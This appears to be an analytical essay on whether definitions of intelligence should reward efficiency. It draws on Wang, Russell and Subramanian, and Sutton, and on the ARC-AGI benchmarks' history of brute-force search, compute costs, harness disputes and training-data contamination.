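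Another reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested avoiding this problem by including a deadline or energy budget in the goal, instead of putting "efficient" in the definition. Wasteful methods would then score lower on that goal. Suppose a slow agent takes a minute to answer each question and is always right, while a quick one takes a second and is right 90% of the time. With no time limit, the slow agent scores 1.0 and the quick one 0.9. If half the questions have a ten-second limit, the slow agent drops to 0.5 and the quick one still gets 0.9.

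This has an advantage over a ratio, because each goal can specify how to trade time against quality, and nobody could find a general rule for that. A surgeon in an emergency and a mathematician working on a proof face different deadlines, and their goals can reflect that. Legg and Hutter's formula would have to change, however, to let the environment keep changing while the agent thinks. Exhaustive search would also still get the highest score on every task without a time limit, so this approach won't satisfy anyone who finds such search unintelligent even when there is no hurry.

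### Intelligence as a way of coping with scarcity

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has argued since the 1990s that the definition of intelligence should include the limits a system works under. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while operating with "insufficient knowledge and resources".

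In Wang's sense, a system has sufficient knowledge if it has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to run that procedure. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table has both. A chess program has sufficient knowledge, because following every line to the end of the game would give perfect play, but it lacks the resources to do this. Someone choosing a career has neither the knowledge nor the resources.

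An intelligent system in this sense must be finite, work in real time, and be open. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and that answers lose value with delay. Being open means that the system cannot reject a task or a fact because it is unfamiliar. Deep Blue was finite and played against a clock, but it was not open because it could handle only chess.

"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but it accepts only sums that it can do, so its resources are always sufficient. Wang uses this difference to distinguish his view from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. A system with bounded rationality could keep its resources sufficient by refusing hard tasks, which Wang does not allow.

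Wang contrasts intelligence with "having a constant and invariant ability", such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary program. He accepts that instinct is usually simpler and more efficient where little changes, and that neither helps in complete chaos. Intelligence is worth having in a world that changes, but slowly enough for experience to be some guide.

Wang's account would explain why exhaustive search seems unintelligent. Trying every possibility works only when a system has enough resources, and he holds that such cases require no intelligence. He also argues that Legg and Hutter have misjudged ordinary usage. Every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit, he says, and people don't usually admire someone for evaluating all the options and picking the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. He describes their definition as aimed at a different problem, rather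 than wrong.

Wang argues that a system can solve a problem despite having insufficient knowledge and resources, because the shortage exists when the system starts. At that point it has no complete procedure to follow and no time to consider everything, even if its first idea turns out to work.

AIXI poses a harder problem for Wang. It has unlimited computation, but it doesn't know which environment it is in and must learn this by acting and observing. An agent with unlimited resources therefore still needs intelligence, unless it also has unlimited knowledge. Because Wang requires a shortage of both knowledge and resources, he has to exclude AIXI even though it learns from experience extremely well. People who consider learning central to intelligence may not accept that.

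Wang's definition also gives little weight to success. He counts a sensible adjustment to past experience as adaptive even if it makes things worse because the future turns out differently. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving task success a slightly larger role, partly to match the way we talk about animals and human experts. This seems right, since we would eventually stop calling a system intelligent if its adjustments never helped, even though one failure after a sensible adjustment tells us little.

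Wang's conditions require a system to work with scarce resources, but a system could meet them all and still waste much of what it had. He comes closer to rewarding efficiency in a later paper, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022), which discusses his own reasoning program, NARS. The program divides its time among competing tasks according to their priority. Wang treats one version's control system as more intelligent than another's if it makes better use of time and memory. He doesn't count improvements that come from training, because he regards those as skill.

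### Efficiency as a means

Newell and Simon took a middle position in the lecture that described intelligence as a reduction in search. They required behaviour to suit a system's ends and adapt to its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity". On this view, a system has to be efficient enough to stay within the limits, but further efficiency doesn't make it more intelligent. The rat's small brain therefore doesn't count in its favour, and Block's table doesn't qualify as intelligent because nobody could build or use it. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the limits, and a program that is too slow to qualify on today's computers may qualify on the next decade's.

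Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), let the machine set the limits. AI theory had traditionally aimed at perfect rationality, which means always choosing the action with the best expected result. They objected that no real machine can meet this requirement. Their alternative is to take a particular machine M and a range of environments E, consider every program p that M can run, and choose the one that performs best:

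best program = the p that maximises V(p, M, E)

V is the performance we can expect from M when it runs p in those environments. The formula has no separate penalty for computation, but V falls when the program computes for so long that it misses opportunities. Their example is a mail-sorting facility, where even a perfect reading of an address is useless if it comes too late to direct the letter.

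This works like the fixed budget that would repair Goertzel's ratio, except that the machine and the deadline set the limit, so the examiner doesn't have to pick an arbitrary one. Exhaustive search can therefore be the right method, as it is for a computer that can check all 1,000 settings of a lock in an instant.

Bounded optimality also avoids a regress. An agent that calculates how long to think spends time on that calculation, and might then need to calculate how long to spend on it, and so on. Russell and Subramanian judge the program as a whole, including any time it spends on such calculations.

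But bounded optimality cannot rank minds by itself. A thermostat may well run the best possible program for its tiny chip, while a person's brain probably falls short of the best its neurons could do. To explain why the person is more intelligent, we have to compare what the two can achieve. Wang objects to bounded optimality because he thinks an intelligent system has to put together a new process for each problem, under unpredictable time pressure, so choosing the best program from a given set misses much of what it does.

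Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their method resource-rational analysis. They work out which strategy would be best for a mind once the time and effort of thinking are taken into account, and then compare it with what people do.

A decision that looks careless can be a good one. Suppose someone has to choose between two options, and each example they recall favours the better one 70% of the time. Going by a single example gives the right choice 70% of the time, and going by the majority of three gives it 78.4% of the time. Suppose also that a right choice earns 1 point and the effort of recalling each example subtracts 0.05 points. The two extra examples then subtract 0.1 points and add only 0.084 on average, so the person should stop at one. If each example subtracts only 0.01 points, the best number is eleven.

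A psychologist using this method can make almost any mistake look optimal if they are free to choose how much time or effort a thought takes. The explanation is convincing only if independent evidence determines that amount.

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) goes further and gives efficiency only "instrumental value". Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept from a given set of examples. A program that has seen frames from Studio Ghibli's films is intelligent at that style if judges cannot reliably tell its pictures from real frames. The measure is how well judges can tell the two apart, so a program that memorises or enumerates everything can qualify.

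Efficiency helps such a system in two ways. If it can produce examples with few resources, it can handle more concepts at once, and if it stores its knowledge compactly, it may find it easier to move on to new concepts when its circumstances change. Ng therefore treats Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency as a separate dimension, and allows that a system can be highly intelligent and slow to learn. But Ng's definition is so broad that it includes a species that produces offspring and a company that keeps producing goods under one brand as expressions of intelligence. Many readers will conclude that intelligence depends on more than the quality of the output.

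### The same mind on worse hardware

Suppose engineers copy a mathematician's mind onto a computer that runs at the speed of her brain and uses the same 20 watts. They then move the copy to hardware that uses 20 kilowatts, a thousand times more power, but the copy still has exactly the same thoughts at the same speed. Is the copy now less intelligent?

Next they move it to hardware that runs a thousand times slower and draws only 20 milliwatts, so each thought takes as much energy as it did at first. An exam problem that took 12 minutes now takes more than eight days. Here it matters whether the answer would still be useful after that long.

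| View of intelligence | Uses 1,000 times the energy | 1,000 times slower, and the world waits | 1,000 times slower, and the world does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement alone | No change | No change | Falls on goals with deadlines |
| Achievement divided by cost | Falls up to 1,000-fold if energy counts | Falls up to 1,000-fold if time counts | Falls further if achievement falls too |
| Adaptation to scarcity | No change | No change in design | No change in design, but worse results |
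| Efficient enough | No change within the energy limit | No change within the time limit | Fails if it misses the time limit |
| Best program for the machine | No change if power is plentiful | No change | A cruder program may now be better |

The ratio gives the least plausible result, because no journal referee could tell a proof by the original from one by the power-hungry copy. A defender of the ratio can avoid this problem by counting steps of computation instead of joules or seconds. The copies then score the same as the original if they achieve as much. This is the best version of the ratio because it makes efficiency a property of the method, but nobody knows how to count the steps in a real brain.

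People who define intelligence as achievement have to decide whether hardware is part of the agent or part of its environment. A commenter in *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a forum discussion, argues that Legg and Hutter's measure correctly ignores how much money an agent has, because wealth is part of the state of the world, while an agent brings its reasoning to every environment. An expensive power supply looks much like money here, but slowness does not, because the slow copy would be slow in every environment.

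Wang could give either answer about the slow copy. He identifies intelligence with the rate at which a system's skills improve, and the copy learns a thousandth as much per day as before but just as much per step of its own processing. The second measure probably suits him better, because he also says that intelligence comes mainly from a system's built-in nature, which has not changed. The copy would still struggle, since a day would seem to it to pass in 86 seconds and much of the world might change too fast for it to adapt.

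Under bounded optimality, the slow copy's program may no longer be the best one for its machine, even though nothing in the mind has deteriorated. If a car is ten seconds away, the copy has time for only a hundredth of a second's worth of ordinary thought, and a simple reflex would serve it better. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker, asymptotic version, under which a program still qualifies if making its machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program for the original machine. A thousand is a fixed factor, so the slowdown does not change whether the copy qualifies.

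The mathematician's mind seems to be as intelligent as before on either machine, but less able to use its intelligence on the slow one when time is short. Some people will insist that quickness is part of intelligence, and timed tests support them, but even they would probably not say that the power-hungry copy had become less intelligent.

The experiment changes only the hardware, so it doesn't show that the amount of computation a method needs is irrelevant. Making a computer a thousand times slower reduces the search depth of a plain minimax chess program by about two half-moves, since each half-move multiplies the number of positions by about 35, and 35² is 1,225. Unlike this fixed slowdown, the gap in computation between exhaustive and selective search grows with every half-move. One can therefore consistently hold that the slow mathematician is still intelligent and that exhaustive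 search is not. Legg and Hutter can't make that distinction, because their formula leaves out both hardware speed and the amount of computation a method needs.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The success of computation in AI may seem to favour Legg and Hutter. The best-known case for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had won "by a large margin".

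Sutton describes a repeated pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from people who rely on more computation. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher who plans for today's computers will see human knowledge as the best way to improve a program, but much more computing power becomes available within a few years.

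Chess is his first example. Many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search. They said brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play overtook Go programs built around human knowledge. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks later replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

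Sutton's account of chess leaves out how much Deep Blue relied on human chess knowledge and alpha-beta pruning. His lesson also does not favour exhaustive search. He names two methods that benefit from more computation, search and learning, and learning can greatly reduce the need for search, as it did for AlphaZero.

Levin's universal program search is a clearer example. It contains no human knowledge of its subject, yet a thousand times more computation lets it find programs only about ten bits longer. Sutton's lesson applies only to methods that convert extra computation into better results at a tolerable rate.

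Sutton has since said much the same. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that researchers need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He and his former student Javed have founded a company that hopes to run a mind with a trillion parameters on 20 watts. Javed conceded that this is impossible with current technology but thought it might be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton evidently sees no conflict between exploiting computation and wanting to use less power.

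The essay is about how to build AI, and people with opposite definitions of intelligence can accept all the history it recounts. Suppose a program with a thousand times more computation outplays one full of expert knowledge. Legg and Hutter would credit the winner for whatever it achieved across environments. Goertzel could agree that it plays better and still score it lower per unit of resources. Russell and Subramanian could say it suits a machine with computing power to spare.

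In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that he likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". That definition sets no limit on how much computation a system may use, although McCarthy disliked brute force in chess programs. He could consistently hold both opinions, because a program can achieve its goal without researchers learning much from it about how thinking works.

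The essay is more relevant to which definition is useful. Wang argues that a good working definition should lead to fruitful research, a test he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If Sutton is right, a definition that penalises computation heavily could push researchers back towards programs full of human knowledge, which need little computation but soon stop improving. Chollet's definition would steer them away from such programs, because it penalises built-in knowledge but not computation.

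## What have tests that reward efficiency found?

Chollet's own tests provide the longest record of how systems do when efficiency counts. ARC Prize has released three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. Their history largely consists of people finding ways to pass by brute force and the designers trying to stop them.

### Searching for the rule

In a made-up puzzle in the format of the first two versions, the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair has several blue shapes on a black background, and the second has only the largest shape, now red. The solver then gets a new grid of blue shapes and has to draw the grid that goes with it.

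Real puzzles give two to six pairs, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Every puzzle has its own rule, and grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right.

A program can't realistically guess the answer, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour even a 10-by-10 grid, but it can search for the rule. Suppose programmers give it 100 building blocks, such as "keep the largest shape" and "turn everything red". It can combine blocks in sequence, test each combination on the example pairs, and submit an answer only when a combination fits them all. Testing on the examples doesn't use up any attempts. At a million combinations a second, the program can test every two-block rule in a hundredth of a second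 and every four-block rule in under two minutes, but testing every eight-block rule would take more than 300 years.

A program of this kind won the first public contest in 2020. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the winning method as a brute-force search through combinations of handmade operations. The program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles and beat 912 other teams. The same approach dominated for the next three years.

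In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet put the highest score achieved by simple enumeration at 50%. Large language models had scored much lower, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024.

The early winners combined brute force with human knowledge, because people had chosen the building blocks with these puzzles in mind. Chollet's formula would count that knowledge against them, but the test can't measure it.

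### What o3 bought with more computation

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which takes a lot of test-time compute (the computation a system uses while answering a question). ARC Prize tested an early version at two settings on 100 hidden puzzles.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
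|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so the costs are estimates. ARC Prize has since recalculated them at $80 per million tokens, the price of a later model, o3-pro.

The larger run used about 170 times as much computation and roughly halved the failures. It cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 per extra puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

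Chollet denied that o3's result was just brute force, arguing that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same scores. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought and uses a trained network to estimate which are promising, much as AlphaZero searches through sequences of moves.

He was probably right about most of the score. Six samples are very few compared with the number of possible rules, so o3 must have been good at choosing what to try, although each sample was about 56,000 tokens long, which left room for plenty of trial and error. The last 12 points look much more like brute force. It is also unclear how new the puzzles were to o3, because OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

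ARC Prize responded by making cost a required part of every reported result.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the fall in cost

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. In the example with 100 building blocks, going from four blocks to eight makes an exhaustive search take 100 million times as long. People take only about ten times as long, averaging 30 seconds a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2.

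ARC Prize also limits spending. Its *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and contest entries get a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. These limits put into practice the fixed budget that repairs Goertzel's ratio. The larger o3 run cost about 11,000 times the contest's budget per puzzle.

Scores within the budget rose quickly. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24%, at about 20 cents a puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, the level set for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). If the 2025 budget still applied, Chen's system scored higher than o3's larger run, and on harder puzzles, for about a ten-thousandth of the cost.

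Costs also dropped outside the contest. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

Prices like these usually leave out the cost of training the model, but the 67 cents in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* covers everything, including training. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. The network scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

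### AlexNot

Case and Danger went much further in cutting costs. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It looks for the shortest program that accounts for the example pairs by repeatedly varying its best candidates and keeping the improvements. Simple pattern-matchers guide it toward operations to try, such as moving or counting objects. AlexNot is a descendant of the 2020 winner, but has much more guidance about where to search.

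AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035, which works out to about $0.00026 per puzzle solved.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 | $0.00026 |
| Nvidia's 2025 winner | Private | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | Public | 75% | Under $8 | Under $11 |

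By the measure in the last column, AlexNot is about 3,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's system, yet it fails 13 of every 15 puzzles. The same problem put the guesser first on Goertzel's measure. AlexNot isn't guessing, though, since a random grid would almost never be right. It solves some of the puzzles with very few resources, and the table doesn't show how many more it would solve with a larger budget.

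The comparison also slightly favors AlexNot, because its developers could look at the public puzzles while building it. But results on hidden puzzles gave AlexNot some support. Case and Danger combined it with Nvidia's system and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either system scored alone. AlexNot took less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles, so it added almost nothing to the running time.

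### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are weaker evidence of quick learning than they seem. A company can ask a model to invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the ones it got right. The company can repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle will then probably resemble something in the training data, even if nobody leaked it, so the model needs to learn very little on the spot.

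ARC Prize believes that this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours. The model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of Gemini's score came from that training.

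Chollet's formula would lower a system's score for this much practice, but the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't take practice into account. Training on so many puzzles is a little like filling in Block's table, except that a trained network can also handle new puzzles similar to its examples.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world gives little advantage.

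ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that practicing on the public games would help less.

The designers also tested the games with a program that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps. It was not supposed to win any level after the first. First levels are easier, and in one public game random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. The designers accept this because that level serves as a tutorial.

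Even so, search did well in a preview contest in the summer of 2025. The winner, with a score of 12.58%, trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up, with 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had visited. Both tried as many actions as they could in the hope of winning.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The test measures action efficiency, or how few moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people. ARC Prize acknowledges that it could have counted data, time, computation or risk, but it chose moves as a single measure to stand for all of them. Moves are a good proxy for experience and risk, since each one reveals something and might lose the game, but they are a poor proxy for computation.

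Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished.

If the baseline is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

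A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failure elsewhere. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

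The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In this made-up example, a system plays a game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Baseline moves | System's moves | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.44) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
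| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.95, which is 39.7% of the total weight of 15. A second limit caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. Here that share is 10/15, or 66.7%, so the cap doesn't change the score. The overall result is the average score across all games.

This scoring avoids the worst fault of Goertzel's ratio. A system that gives up quickly gets nothing, because only finished levels count, and a very fast one can score at most 15% higher than a person. ARC Prize also stops a system once it has used five times the median person's moves, so endless trial and error earns nothing.

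But a single score now combines how far a system gets with how efficiently it plays. A system could score 40% by matching people on three levels out of five and then getting stuck, or by finishing every level with 58% more moves than the baseline.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this means only that at least two people out of ten completed each one. A score of 100% means playing as efficiently as a typical person among those who succeeded, and OpenAI has estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports a similar gap for the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

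### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and did things the testers had not seen a model do before, such as translating games into algebraic notation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

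GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 and 99.9% at about $19,000. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and stores its notes and state. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long.

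Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also became cheaper to run when it thought harder:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard harness, raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum increased its score by 24 points and cut the cost by almost half. ARC Prize attributes this to the model solving the games in fewer moves when it thinks more. Each move requires another call to the model, so making fewer moves saves more than the extra thinking costs. With o3, by contrast, a higher score had cost 170 times as much. The results differ because o3 used the extra computation to sample the same puzzle more times, while Astra used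 it to choose better moves.

By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### The argument over the harness

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol played, the harness threw away its private reasoning after each move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

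Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

This is a fair criticism of a test that compares models with people. Human players remember why they made their last move, and a test of how quickly they learn wouldn't erase that memory every turn. ARC Prize wanted a simple harness that treated every model the same, but this can hurt some models much more than others.

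Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder quotes him saying that settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He admitted that comparisons between companies would become harder, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports their settings and costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

The choice can even change which model comes first:

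| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These are the December figures from Faisal, except for Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's results table. That table doesn't list the harness, but it appears to be the provider's, because the table's figure for Gemini matches the one in the last column.

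Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates progress. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large gain for two months. The better harness accounts for the other 37 points.

However, the headline of Constantin's article is exaggerated, because a harness can preserve good reasoning only if the model produces it. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not reach 62.7% in the standard harness with any amount of thinking that ARC Prize tried.

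ARC Prize has a better case against harnesses that people build specifically for these games. It hired researchers to write general harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University that lets the model search its own history with code, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness helped only where its designers' ideas happened to fit the game, so the designers deserve credit for a good part of the 97.1%.

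Specialised systems can also be very cheap to run. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard by running a compressed open-source model on one graphics card for nine hours. The system tries short batches of moves, then records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. If such a card rents for $3 an hour, the run costs $27, about a thousandth of what Astra cost in the standard harness. But Frieder designed the system for this test and gave it extra training on records of earlier play, whereas ARC Prize wants its official scores to come from models without special preparation.

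### Searching inside a model of the game

A system can still get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 by brute force if it searches internally. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, calculations or discarded attempts inside the system. The game also waits while the player thinks, as Legg and Hutter's environments do.

Suppose a level takes ten moves to win and each turn offers four choices. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. A system that tried them all in the game would need about ten million moves, far beyond the limit. A system that had worked out the rules could write its own copy of the game, try the million sequences there in a few seconds, and then play the ten winning moves in the real game. It would match or beat the human baseline even though it had searched exhaustively.

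Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that works partly in this way. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the standard harness. Scores on the public games are weak evidence, since ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Still, the jump suggests that finding the right rules is harder for a model than planning with them.

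The rules are hard to find by brute force. After 20 moves, many sets of rules may fit everything the player has seen, and telling them apart takes more moves. The player has to guess which rules are likely and choose moves that test the guess. That is much closer to what Newell and Simon meant by using the structure of a problem. ARC-AGI-3 therefore penalises blind search at the stage where insight matters most, even though it lets a system search without limit once the rules are known.

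Astra seems to have been good at this stage. ARC Prize found that it described the games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It probably did not depend on long written searches. Constantin reports that it scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, two points below its score at maximum effort. This evidence is indirect, because a large network computes a great deal even when it writes nothing down.

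Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or no more than $21 a game. Astra needed fewer moves than most of the testers but cost at least 16 times as much per game.

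## Do today's AI systems solve hard problems by brute force?

Most of the price of a run like Astra's comes from test-time compute. A developer can use this compute to let a model reason for longer, ask it the same question many times, add a checker to choose among the answers, or have several models work as a team. All of these are kinds of search, and any of them can be well guided or nearly blind.

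A model that reasons for longer can discard ideas that fail and try others before it answers, but the extra reasoning isn't always necessary. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle.

Repeated sampling works because a language model generates its words partly at random, so the same question produces different answers. A checker, such as a set of test cases for a program, can pick out a good one. The checker can also report what is wrong with an answer so that the model can revise it. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop, and ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "refinement is intelligence". Poetiq put such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from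 $0.81 to $31.

Teams combine these methods. In Frieder's entry for the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest, several agents write and test programs separately, then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

### What more attempts can buy

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

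1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a single problem, this rises quickly once n is close to 1/p. Test scores rise more slowly, because a test contains problems of very different difficulty. The last column of this table shows the score on a made-up test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems:

| Attempts | Easy (p = 10%) | Medium (p = 1%) | Hard (p = 0.01%) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 4% |
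| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 15 to 30 points. The system itself does not change, though such a steady rise can make it seem to be getting cleverer.

The results for o3 suggest a similar spread of difficulty. If its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles had been equally hard and it had recognised every correct answer, its score of 75.7% with six samples would mean that each sample had about a 21% chance of success. With 1,024 samples, o3 would then have solved every puzzle, but it solved 87.5%. The remaining puzzles must have been much harder for o3, or it produced correct answers and failed to select them.

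That second possibility shows why the checker matters. The table assumes a perfect checker. Without a checker, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. Suppose a single sample from a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among thousands of samples will almost always pick that wrong answer.

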